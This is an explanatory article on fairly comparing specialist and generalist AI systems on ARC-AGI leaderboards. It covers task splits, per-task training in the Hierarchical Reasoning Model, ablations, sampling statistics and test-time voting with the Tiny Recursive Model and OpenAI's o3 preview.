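# Comparing specialist and generalist AI systems fairly on shared leaderboards

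## What goes into a leaderboard score

A leaderboard ranks AI systems by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. Researchers use leaderboards to see which ideas work, companies quote them in product launches, and forecasters use them as a record of AI progress. Most leaderboards accept any system that returns answers in the right format, so a program built for one test can appear next to a commercial language model that also drafts contracts and writes software.

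This happens often with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. François Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop in 2024, now tests systems on the puzzles and publishes the scores. In 2025 the foundation tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a neural network from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. HRM has only 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers (also called weights) that store what a network has learned. It solved 32% of a hidden set of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks at $1.48 a task, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose language model, scored 33.0% on the same set at $0.569 a task, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

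That is a gap of one puzzle. With 100 tasks, the choice of puzzles alone gives a score near one third a standard error of almost five percentage points, so the two systems tie on accuracy. HRM started from random weights and trained on the solved examples that come with the test puzzles, and it cannot attempt a puzzle outside that training. Gemini instead received each puzzle in a prompt and answered with weights that Google had fixed beforehand.

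HRM is a specialist system, meaning that its makers designed, trained or tuned it for one benchmark or one narrow domain. Gemini is a generalist system, a model that its maker offers for many uses, with the benchmark as just one task among them. Many entries fall between the two. Teams in the ARC Prize contest often take a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on puzzles, many of them synthetic, until it is no longer a general-purpose model. Others leave the weights unchanged and wrap a general model in software written for the benchmark. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, did this in 2024 when he had OpenAI's GPT-4o write and refine many small Python programs for each puzzle and submitted the output of the most promising ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks some of these differences by separating base language models, reasoning systems and "Kaggle systems",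 which are purpose-built entries to the contest, hosted on the website Kaggle.

### One puzzle, worked through

An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 task consists of small grids whose cells take one of ten colours, written as the digits 0 to 9. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the format: two or more demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its finished output grid, then one or more test inputs whose outputs the solver must produce. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30. Here is an invented task, much smaller and easier than most real ones:

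```
Demonstration 1           Demonstration 2           Test pair

0 3 0      0 3 0          0 0 0      0 0 0          0 0 4      ? ? ?
0 0 0  ->  0 3 0          5 0 0  ->  5 0 0          0 0 0  ->  ? ? ?
0 0 0      0 3 0          0 0 0      5 0 0          7 0 0      ? ? ?
```

Each colour runs down its column from the cell where it starts. The first demonstration alone could also suggest that a coloured cell fills its whole column, but the second rules that out because the cell above the 5 stays empty. In the correct answer, the right-hand column is all 4s and the 7 stays alone in its corner.

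Scoring is all or nothing. A solver that sticks to the whole-column rule gets no credit, even though seven of its nine cells are right. Solvers get two attempts per test input. Chollet's original version allowed three, to accommodate accidental mistakes and tasks with a slightly ambiguous rule. If a task has several test inputs, the solver must get every one right.

### Public, semi-private and private tasks

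Anyone can download 800 of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks with their answers. Half form the public training set, which introduces the format and basic concepts. The other half form the public evaluation set, which developers use to check their own systems. The evaluation answers are on GitHub, and ARC Prize warned in 2024, in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, that language-model companies routinely train on GitHub's contents. A good score on the public evaluation set may therefore partly reflect memorization.

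For its contest, ARC Prize keeps a private set of 100 tasks and runs the entries offline. This excludes commercial models, which run on their owners' servers and can't be tested without sending the tasks out. In mid-2024 the foundation added a semi-private set of another 100 tasks for testing these models. It requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges in its *Official Testing Policy* that some tasks may still leak over time. Scores can also leak a little information about the offline tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, each giving a small hint about which approaches work on them.

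The sets also differ in difficulty. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks are easier than the hidden ones, and ARC Prize rejects a result if the system's public and semi-private scores differ by more than ten percentage points. For ARC-AGI-2, its staff matched the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one point, and the allowed gap between a system's scores is three points. In ARC-AGI-3, a newer version made of small interactive games, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use* lists 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games, and adds that ARC Prize does not accept public scores as a measure of progress because developers can tune against them.

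ARC scores from different task sets are not on the same scale, but people do mix them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced HRM in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* and presented its score on the public evaluation tasks alongside commercial models' semi-private scores from the official leaderboard. The opening pair of scores doesn't have this problem, because both come from the semi-private set.

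### The ingredients

The split, meaning the set of tasks behind a score, is one ingredient of that score. There are six more.

*Training regime* is what a system trained on before the test, and how closely that data resembled the test. Outsiders can inspect it for HRM, whose code is public, but for commercial models they mostly depend on what the company discloses. Models with the same product name may have been trained differently. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports OpenAI's statement that the preview of its o3 model had trained on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and that the o3 later released to customers was a different model without such direct training. Outsiders can sometimes infer training data from a model's output. Chollet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours, and it reasoned about "Green (3)" and "Magenta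 (6)", which is the correct ARC colour code. They take this as a strong sign that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, though they cannot measure how much it helped.

*Per-task training*, also called test-time training, means updating a model's weights on a task's worked examples before the model attempts that task. In the invented puzzle, the system would adjust its weights until it turned both demonstration inputs into their outputs, then attempt the test input. The rules permit this, and the test output stays hidden throughout. A language model that reads the same demonstrations in its prompt has the same information, but its weights don't change.

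The next ingredient is the *number of samples* and how a system combines them. Rotating the invented puzzle or swapping its colours doesn't change the underlying rule, so a system can solve many altered copies, undo the alteration in each answer, and count which grid comes up most often. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure for this test-time voting, which is to group identical grids, rank them by votes, and break ties with the model's own confidence estimate. Suppose a model gets a certain puzzle right in 30% of its samples, and no single wrong grid appears in more than 10%. A vote over a thousand samples will almost always pick the right grid, even though a single sample is usually wrong. But if one wrong grid is more common than the right one, extra samples make the vote more likely to pick the wrong grid.

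People easily confuse samples with *attempts*, the answers that a system submits. The usual notation is pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k submitted answers is right. ARC allows two attempts, so its scores are pass@2. A solver with a 30% chance of being right on each of two independent attempts would score 1 − 0.7², or 51%. A pass@1 score from one paper and a pass@2 score from another can therefore differ widely with no difference in ability. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the gain is usually smaller.

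A score also depends on the *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tests commercial models with a minimal harness, which gives the model the task and takes back a grid, with no code interpreter or web search. Greenblatt's program-writing setup is a far more elaborate harness.

The last ingredient is *cost*. Money can buy improvements in nearly every other ingredient, since longer reasoning and more samples raise accuracy but take computing power. "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science," ARC Prize wrote. The foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* made cost a required part of a reported result, after a test in which the computing budget varied enormously between runs. ARC Prize calculates cost from public retail prices, caps a run at $10,000, and reports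 a single run without averaging. A small model can still be expensive to run. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* points out that networks of HRM's type pass each puzzle through the same few layers repeatedly, and that voting multiplies the cost by the number of altered copies.

Filled in for the opening pair, the list looks like this:

| Ingredient | HRM | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Preview) |
|---|---|---|
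| Training regime | ARC-style puzzles only, from random weights | Broad training on data that Google has not fully disclosed |
| Per-task training | Yes | No |
| Samples | 1,000 altered copies per test input in the published recipe, then a vote | Whatever Google's service does internally |
| Attempts | Two | Two |
| Harness | Its own training and voting pipeline | ARC Prize's bare harness |
| Split | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private |
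| Cost per task | $1.48, training included | $0.569 at retail prices |

Only two rows match. Even the figures in the cost row aren't comparable, because HRM's covers its entire training while Gemini's is the price of a query, and nobody outside Google knows how much of the model's training cost that price recovers. Little of this information appears next to a score. Entries in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which also lists HRM, give a short description, the split and the total cost. Readers have to look in the paper or the code for the number of votes or the training data.

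### Priors, experience and Chollet's formula

Chollet built the benchmark because he thought raw scores misled people about intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) starts its argument with chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can reasonably infer a general ability to learn. The inference fails for a chess program, whose skill may come from rules its programmers wrote or from more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. With enough built-in knowledge (which he calls priors) or training data (experience), developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task. The score then reflects the knowledge and data they supplied and doesn't show how well the system would cope with something new.

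He proposes to measure skill-acquisition efficiency instead: how much skill a system gains, on tasks that demand generalization, per unit of prior knowledge and experience. Simplified, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} \;\approx\; \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

The full version also weights each task by its value and averages over the different courses of training that a system might go through.

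Chollet measures the quantities other than skill by the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch, but only 600 if it can reuse any part of the untrained system. The system's priors for that task are then 0.4, the fraction it already contained. Experience, measured on the same scale, is the relevant new information the system receives during training. Generalization difficulty measures how far the simplest rule that fits the training examples falls short of a rule that passes the test. If the system learns from only the first demonstration in the invented puzzle, the simplest fitting rule is "fill the whole column", which fails the test, so the difficulty is above zero. When the simplest fitting rule also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for solving the task. Other things being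 equal, a system that reaches a given skill with priors and experience adding up to 0.4 counts as twice as intelligent as one that needed 0.8.

The formula counts only information relevant to the task as a prior. Whatever Gemini contains about tax law or French grammar therefore barely counts against it, while all of HRM's training was relevant, so HRM's much smaller size doesn't guarantee it a higher score on this measure. The true values can't be calculated in any case, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet advises comparing the intelligence of two systems only if they can learn the same range of tasks, reach the same level of skill and start from similar priors. HRM and Gemini roughly meet the skill condition but not the other two.

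Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills is disputed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue in reply to Chollet, accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet himself does not claim to offer the "one true" definition. His narrower point, that a score is weak evidence about learning ability without information on the system's priors and experience, holds even if his definition is rejected. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 address this point only in part, since they fix the number of demonstrations per task but leave prior training uncontrolled. ARC-AGI-3 goes further by counting the actions a player needs to finish each level, which ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presents as the series' first formal measure of learning efficiency. This count still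 leaves out any experience gained before the game.

### Three questions behind a comparison

Readers don't always want to know about a system's learning ability. Chollet writes that skill at a task is a perfectly good measure when doing that task as specified is the system's whole purpose. How much the mismatched rows in the table matter therefore depends on whether the reader is asking about learning ability or skill at the task.

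To find out which method learns better, a researcher has to change only the method and keep the training data, computing budget, and number of samples and attempts as equal as possible. The opening pair cannot answer this question because almost everything differs between the two. It would be more informative to compare HRM's score with that of an ordinary network of the same size in the same pipeline.

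A buyer wants to know which product is more useful. The systems don't need equal training for this comparison, because customers get whatever training the maker supplied. Price matters, as do the range of jobs the system can do and whether it can take on a new one without retraining. For nearly any buyer, these factors make Gemini the better choice despite the tied scores. The choice of harness still matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes how models compare under one minimal interface from how well a model performs with the memory features its own provider designed for it, which a buyer will normally have switched on.

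Safety testers and some forecasters instead want to know the most that anyone can achieve with current techniques. Only the best result matters for that purpose, so per-task training, heavy voting and custom harnesses are all legitimate, as is ranking specialists and generalists together. The effort testers put into prompts, tools, sampling and fine-tuning to bring out what a model can do is called elicitation. Any score they obtain is a lower bound, and a loose one if they put little effort into elicitation. Gemini's 33.0% came from a bare harness with no per-task training, so it is only a lower bound on what the model could do on these puzzles.

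## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: training on the evaluation tasks' own examples

In June 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that HRM, a network with 27 million parameters, no pretraining and about 1,000 training examples, had solved 40.3% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. (ARC Prize gives the figure as 41%.) They compared this with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and credited HRM's architecture, which imitates how the brain works at several speeds at once. By mid-August, ARC Prize had counted more than 4 million views of discussions on X. IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?* overstates the result by listing OpenAI's o3 among the models that HRM beat. Wang and colleagues had compared HRM with o3-mini-high, a smaller model.

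The architecture mattered less than the training regime. HRM was trained on the demonstration pairs from the same 400 tasks it was scored on. This broke no rule, because those pairs come with every ARC task and any solver may use them. But it makes HRM a very different kind of system from the language models on the same chart.

### How HRM answers a puzzle

The "1,000 examples" were 960 tasks. According to ARC Prize, 400 came from the public training set, 160 from ConceptARC (a related public benchmark) and 400 from the public evaluation set. For the evaluation tasks, HRM trained only on the demonstration pairs, not on the test outputs. This is easy to misread because "training examples" can mean either the 400 training tasks or the demonstrations inside every task, including the evaluation tasks.

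The pipeline begins with augmentation, in which software makes up to 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating, flipping and shifting the grids and swapping their colours. For example, in the invented puzzle from the previous section, each colour runs down its column. After a quarter turn clockwise, each colour runs left along its row. The 960 tasks yield up to 960,000 variants, each containing several pairs.

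Next, the pipeline splits every variant into single input-output pairs and labels each pair with an identifier that combines a code for the task with a code for the alteration. Each identifier has its own row in a large table of learned numbers. The network receives one input grid and its identifier's row, and must produce the output grid without seeing the other demonstrations alongside the input. A grid with a lone 3 in the top row doesn't show whether the colour should run down, fill the column or stay put, so the rule has to come from the identifier's row. Training adjusts that row, along with the rest of the network, until the demonstration inputs produce the demonstration outputs.

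HRM works on each grid in bursts. Within a burst, a slow module for planning and a fast module for details take turns updating the network's internal state. The network then produces a draft answer and an estimate of whether to stop. If it continues, the internal state goes into another burst. During training, the pipeline compares the draft with the correct output and adjusts the weights after every burst. ARC Prize calls this cycle the outer loop.

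At test time, HRM solves 1,000 altered copies of the test input, each with the matching identifier, and chooses the two grids to submit by vote.

The 27 million parameters do not include the table of identifiers. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) calculated the table's size for the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a successor to HRM with the same labelling scheme. With a thousand tasks, a thousand variants per task and 512 numbers per variant, the table has 512 million parameters, compared with 7 million in the rest of the network. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a developer named Vakde makes the same complaint about HRM and suggests calling the headline number "active" weights, since each answer uses only one row of the table. That seems right, because the number describes the computation behind one answer reasonably well but leaves out most of what the system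 learned.

### What drove the score

After its check on hidden tasks, ARC Prize ran a series of ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and leave the rest unchanged. Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI lab Ndea, led the work. The ablation scores come from the public evaluation set.

His team first replaced HRM's two-module network with an ordinary transformer, the standard design behind language models, with the same 27 million parameters. The transformer came within about five points of HRM without any tuning. With a single pass through the outer loop, the two scored the same. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

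The outer loop could explain the difference between this result and the original paper's, in which HRM more than doubled the score of a same-size transformer. Wang and colleagues attribute that gain to two changes, the new architecture and the mechanism that decides how many bursts to run. ARC Prize kept the outer loop for both networks. It also found that going from one loop to eight doubled HRM's score, so the loop alone could produce a gap about as large as the one the paper credited to both changes.

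The first extra pass through the loop added 13 points. Most of the loop's benefit came during training. A model trained with 16 loops but run with only one at test time beat a model limited to one loop throughout by more than 15 points. Letting the network decide when to stop gained only a few points over a fixed 16 loops. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), a later paper on networks of this type, also concludes that HRM's gains may come largely from recurrence and not from its hierarchy. Vakde, who reached 44% on the same public tasks with a plain transformer and no recursion, thinks even this goes too far. The two results are compatible because HRM depends heavily on its loop, while other systems can reach similar scores without one.

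The number of altered copies per task also affected HRM's score, but the paper's 1,000 was more than necessary. The score was close to its maximum with 300 copies and within 4% of it with 30. The copies helped more as training material than as extra votes.

In the most revealing ablation, ARC Prize removed the 400 training tasks and the 160 ConceptARC tasks from the training data, leaving only the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks. HRM still scored 31%, about three quarters of its original score. ARC Prize describes this as "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time", an unfortunate phrase because the training data didn't include the test outputs on which HRM is scored. The network stores a rule that fits the demonstrations, and it gets credit only if that rule also works on the test input.

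### One puzzle at a time

Even in that ablation, HRM could learn from 400 tasks at once, so what it learned from one evaluation task, such as how to copy a shape, could help with another. ARC Prize didn't have time to train a separate HRM for each task, but guessed that the result would be close to that of CompressARC, a system that does all its learning on a single puzzle.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) bases CompressARC on the idea that the shortest program that prints a whole puzzle, including the missing grid, will probably fill that grid correctly. The invented puzzle has 54 cells, including the nine unknown ones. A program that stores every cell separately can put anything in the missing grid. If it instead stores the three inputs and the instruction "run each colour downwards", the instruction determines the missing grid, and the program can be shorter when the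 grids are large.

Searching through all possible programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu use a network with 76,000 parameters that turns random noise into a complete puzzle. Training minimizes the sum of two quantities:

$$\text{information carried by the noise} \;+\; \text{information needed to correct errors in the known grids}$$

The unknown grid adds nothing to the second term. The network fills it with whatever follows from the patterns that helped it compress the rest. After 2,000 training steps on each puzzle, or about 20 minutes, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks. (ARC Prize cites 21%.)

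CompressARC has very little experience in Chollet's sense, but many priors. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to decide what to build into it, including layers that extend patterns and shift objects by one cell, and a structure that treats rotated or recoloured puzzles alike. For comparison, they trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on one puzzle at a time, and it solved three tasks out of 400 (0.75%). CompressARC scored 20% with the same data, so nearly all of the difference came from the system's design.

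Two later results bear on ARC Prize's guess. When Vakde trained the plain transformer on each puzzle separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained an image-processing transformer called VARC from random weights on one task at a time, and it scored 26.4%. Neither model is HRM, but both scores are not far from CompressARC's.

| System | Trained on | Public ARC-AGI-1 score |
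|---|---|---|
| U-Net (Liao and Gu) | The target puzzle's demonstrations | 0.75% |
| CompressARC (Liao and Gu) | The target puzzle | 20% |
| Plain transformer, separate runs (Vakde) | The target puzzle | 20% |
| VARC without earlier training (Hu and colleagues) | The target puzzle's demonstrations | 26.4% |
| HRM, reduced data (ARC Prize) | Demonstrations of all 400 evaluation tasks | 31% |
| HRM, full data (ARC Prize) | The same, plus 560 other tasks | 41% |

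However, joint training is not always better. VARC normally trains on the 400 public training tasks first and adapts to the evaluation tasks afterwards. Hu and colleagues found that adapting to each evaluation task separately beat adapting to all of them together by about ten points. They suspect that too much joint training on the evaluation tasks makes the network forget what it learned earlier. For HRM, *How to Train Your HRM* reports the best results from fine-tuning on all training and evaluation tasks together, using at least twice as much test-time computation for this as for per-task specialization. HRM starts from nothing, so it has to learn about grids, colours and shapes partly from the other evaluation tasks.

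### Does the drop on hidden tasks show overfitting?

HRM scored 41% on the 400 public tasks and 32% on the 100 semi-private ones. The nine-point drop might mean that its developers had tuned their method to the public tasks, but it might also be luck in which tasks ended up in each set. If a system solves a fraction *p* of *n* tasks drawn at random from a large pool, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the two scores:

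$$\sqrt{\frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{400}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points} \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{100}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}$$

The standard error of the difference is the square root of 2.5² + 4.7², or about 5.3 points, so the drop is 1.7 standard errors. If the sets were equally hard and HRM equally good at both, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 9% of the time. The 95% interval for the true drop runs from roughly −1 to 19 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no drop to a severe one.

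The two ARC-AGI-1 sets may also differ in difficulty. ARC Prize has not calibrated them against each other, and it expected a small drop. It considers nine points to be on the high side of normal variation, and says that an overfitted HRM might have fallen to 10% or less. The result rules out a drop that large, but milder tuning to the public set could still have contributed to the gap, and 100 tasks are too few to detect it.

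The hidden test also could not show whether an already trained HRM can solve puzzles it has not seen. HRM cannot answer a puzzle without a trained identifier, so ARC Prize had to train it on the hidden tasks' demonstrations before scoring it. A single run of nine hours and 16 minutes covered both training and answering. The 32% score is therefore evidence only that the recipe works on new puzzles once someone retrains the network on them.

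With a score of 32% on the hidden semi-private tasks, HRM loses the lead over o3-mini-high that Wang and colleagues called substantial. The 34.5% for o3-mini-high was already a semi-private score, so HRM is slightly behind, by a margin well within sampling error. HRM is still ahead of Claude 3.7, which scored 21.2%.

HRM scored a reported 5% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks and 2% on the hidden ones, two sets that ARC Prize has matched for difficulty. Each set has 120 tasks, so HRM solved about six public tasks and two or three hidden ones, too few to tell a real drop from chance. An outside rerun, described in the blog post *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, reproduced the 41% on ARC-AGI-1 but got 0% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC Prize did not consider 2% meaningful progress on ARC-AGI-2.

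### Is it fair to train on the demonstrations?

This kind of training uses the evaluation tasks' demonstrations but not the answers that count towards the score, so critics are wrong to call it "training on the test" in the usual sense. ARC Prize found no leakage of those answers in HRM. A language model gets the same demonstrations in its prompt, also without the finished test grids. Vakde, who faced the same criticism, replies that ARC tests the ability to learn a new rule from a few examples, so each task is supposed to supply its own training data.

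On the public set, HRM's score may even be less suspect than a commercial model's, because HRM's training data is open to inspection and the commercial model may well have trained on the published answers.

The case against the comparison is that Gemini needs only another prompt to attempt a new puzzle, while HRM has no identifier for the puzzle and cannot attempt it until someone adds its demonstrations to the training data and trains the model again. N8 Programs, a pseudonymous commentator in a *Bluesky Thread* (2025), admired the architecture but called this limitation the paper's one red flag. The commentator thought that recalling a stored rule by a preset label was the opposite of learning from a few examples, and suggested keeping the trained network, giving the new puzzle a fresh identifier, and tuning only that identifier on 20 to 30 altered copies of the demonstrations.

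McGovern later tried something close to this with TRM. He started from a network already trained on public puzzles, gave unseen puzzles new identifiers, and trained only the identifiers. The score was near zero, while retraining the whole network worked much better. If the network had already contained a general set of tools, a new identifier should have been enough to select the right ones. Apparently it had to learn new tools instead, which supports the view that HRM-type systems learn particular tasks more than they learn how to learn.

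The HRM team told ARC Prize that supplying the demonstrations as context had worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that identifiers did significantly better on the small official one. *BDH-CQ* (2026) presents a 150-million-parameter model that learns each rule from context instead. The model scored 29.5% on the public set. Its listed training sources do not include the evaluation tasks, but they do include large synthetic collections and privately curated examples, so it trained on many more similar puzzles instead. An outside audit reproduced the score through black-box testing, which cannot reveal what the private examples contained.

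Per-task training can raise scores substantially. The model card for *arc tiny transformer models* reports 9% for a 50-million-parameter transformer that gave one answer per public task without adapting. With per-task training, 128 altered candidates and a second attempt, the same model reached 47.75%. Because three things changed at once, the full 39-point gain cannot be attributed to per-task training alone. Still, a chart that shows the higher score next to a language model's unadapted score compares an adapted system with an unadapted one.

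HRM also gets all the test puzzles together, while a language model usually gets them one at a time. Hu and colleagues point out that one can't generally assume unseen tasks will arrive as a batch. Vakde concedes that this objection is valid and that it also applies to cost. ARC Prize's figure of $1.48 per task is the cost of one training run divided by 100 puzzles. Someone using the same method on a single new puzzle would pay more than $1.48, because the training cost would no longer be split among 100 puzzles.

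Training on the demonstrations is therefore a legitimate way to take the test, and HRM's score is a fair result for a method of learning from very little data. But the score is poor evidence that a small network reasons better than a large language model. Supporting that claim would require giving the language model the same chance to adapt, or testing HRM on new puzzles without retraining, and the original chart included neither comparison. In 2025, N8 Programs similarly praised HRM's efficiency but warned against any one-to-one comparison with language models.

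### How later researchers drew the comparison

Hu and colleagues' VARC, with 18 million parameters, solved 54.5% of the public evaluation tasks, and an ensemble of several networks reached 60.4%. They make a "system-level" comparison with language models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, and separately discuss a "controlled" comparison with HRM and TRM, which, like VARC, start from random weights and train only on ARC data. VARC's initial training excludes the evaluation tasks. At test time, it adapts to each task using only that task's demonstrations, which takes about 70 seconds on one graphics processor, and then answers.

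This is a clear improvement on a single ranking, but the comparison is not fully "controlled". VARC's initial training used 1,000 extra generated examples for each training task, about 400,000 pairs. HRM's 960 tasks did not include that collection, but did include ConceptARC and the evaluation demonstrations. The system-level table also compares VARC's public score with the language models' leaderboard scores, which come from a different set of tasks. The HRM paper has the same mismatch.

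*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It uses the same data, augmentations and number of passes through the training set as TRM, but changes the network and its optimizer settings. It reports a score of 50.0%, 5.4 points above TRM's published score. It notes that some models score higher, but that their training typically isn't matched. For example, one uses twice as many network blocks and trains for twice as long.

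Vakde's earlier post, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, put a public-set score of 27.5% on a chart of hidden-set scores and said the model beat every language model that answers without extended reasoning. Vakde called the mixed chart "shady" in the post itself. After criticism, Vakde dropped the language models from the later write-up and compared the new system only with CompressARC, HRM and TRM, which also train at test time. The charts now show the total cost of training and answering, 67 cents for the whole public set, instead of a cost per task. Vakde's reasons are that a language model's listed price leaves out its enormous earlier training, and that with enough such training a developer can make almost any test familiar. The systems on the narrower chart differ in fewer ways, though it no longer supports a claim about beating language models.

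McGovern ran into a more practical problem. He wanted to enter TRM in the 2025 ARC Prize contest, whose computing limit allowed only about one thirty-second of the training that TRM's recipe requires. He therefore planned to train on public puzzles beforehand and adapt the network briefly to the hidden ones during the contest. To choose an adaptation method, he needed to test the options on puzzles the network had not seen. But the standard recipe trains on the demonstrations of the public evaluation tasks, the only public puzzles known to match the hidden ones in difficulty, so he could not use those tasks for the test.

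He tried holding back ten evaluation tasks, and the adapted network solved none. This is weak evidence because a system with a true success rate of 6.67%, the score he eventually got on the semi-private tasks, would fail all ten about half the time. He also rehearsed with a network trained on ARC-AGI-1, although those puzzles are much easier and six of them reappear in the public ARC-AGI-2 set. Otherwise, he relied on the contest itself, which allowed one submission a day. Holding back half of the 120 evaluation tasks would have given him a better rehearsal, but with only 60 puzzles to measure it on. A network trained on 60 tasks is also not directly comparable with one trained on 120.

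## Voting over many samples: the Tiny Recursive Model and OpenAI's o3 preview

HRM chooses its answer to each puzzle by a vote among its answers to 1,000 altered copies. Its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), does the same. General-purpose models can also draw many samples, and OpenAI's o3 preview used 1,024 per puzzle for its best ARC-AGI-1 score in December 2024. Such a score reflects both a system's accuracy on a single try and how much it gains from choosing among many tries. The gain can be large, but it depends on how much the wrong answers differ from one another.

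### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Suppose a system has probability *p* of solving a certain puzzle on each sample, and the samples are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* samples is right is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The chance that at least one sample is right rises quickly with the number of samples. A system that is right only 1% of the time has a 99.997% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 samples. But the system must also be able to pick that answer out, because ARC accepts only two answers. The usual method is a vote. Language-model researchers call this self-consistency or majority voting, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, not a majority.

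Take a puzzle on which a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, at 10% each. Then take another on which the right answer comes up 30% of the time, one tempting wrong answer 40%, and three others 10% each. With ties broken at random, the chances of success are:

| | Right 40%, errors scattered | Right 30%, one wrong answer 40% |
|---|---|---|
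| One sample | 40% | 30% |
| pass@10 | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Vote over 3 samples | 47% | 31% |
| Vote over 100 samples | Over 99.9% | About 11% |
| Vote over 1,000 samples | Practically 100% | Under 0.1% |

The model is wrong more often than right on both puzzles, and ten samples almost always include the right answer to either. Voting solves the first puzzle because the right answer is still the most common one, but it fails on the second because a wrong answer is more common. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that if the most common answer is wrong but the right one is possible, then as samples accumulate, the vote's accuracy falls toward zero while the chance that at least one sample is right rises toward one. Over a whole benchmark, the voting score approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

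ARC allows two attempts, so a system can submit its two most common answers. On the second puzzle, the right answer is the runner-up, so doing so will almost always solve it, given enough samples. Submitting two answers fails only when at least two different wrong answers get more votes than the right one.

The pass@k formula applies to individual puzzles, not to a benchmark average. Two models might both score 30% with single samples. If one has a 30% chance on every puzzle, ten samples will include a correct answer for 97% of them. If the other always solves the same 30% of the puzzles and no others, more samples won't raise its score.

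Voting works well on many tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a rise in accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems from voting over 40 samples from Google's PaLM model. The book also claims that accuracy keeps rising with more samples, which is false in general, as the second puzzle shows. The problem also occurs in practice. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small language models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it tested. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's own uncertainty about its words reliably showed which problems to vote on.

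Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, may be more exposed to this failure. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested the same models with reasoning on and off, collecting 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, so agreement among samples was weaker evidence of a right answer. Weighting votes by the models' confidence didn't help. None of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model beat a plain vote after statistical correction.

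A system can avoid the problem if it can check answers as well as count them. Greenblatt's system, which scored 43.0% on the semi-private tasks at a total cost of $40,000 according to ARC Prize, writes programs and can run each one on the demonstrations before applying it to the test input. A rare program that reproduces all the demonstrations can therefore beat a common one that fails. TRM outputs only a grid, which can't be tested on the demonstrations.

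### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented TRM as a simpler and smaller version of HRM. It replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with a single two-layer network, which has 7 million parameters excluding the table of puzzle identifiers. The network keeps a draft answer and a separate scratch state. In each cycle, it updates the scratch state six times and then revises the draft once. Three cycles make up a round, and the network runs 16 rounds, each starting from the result of the last. TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with two attempts, ahead of HRM's 40.3%.

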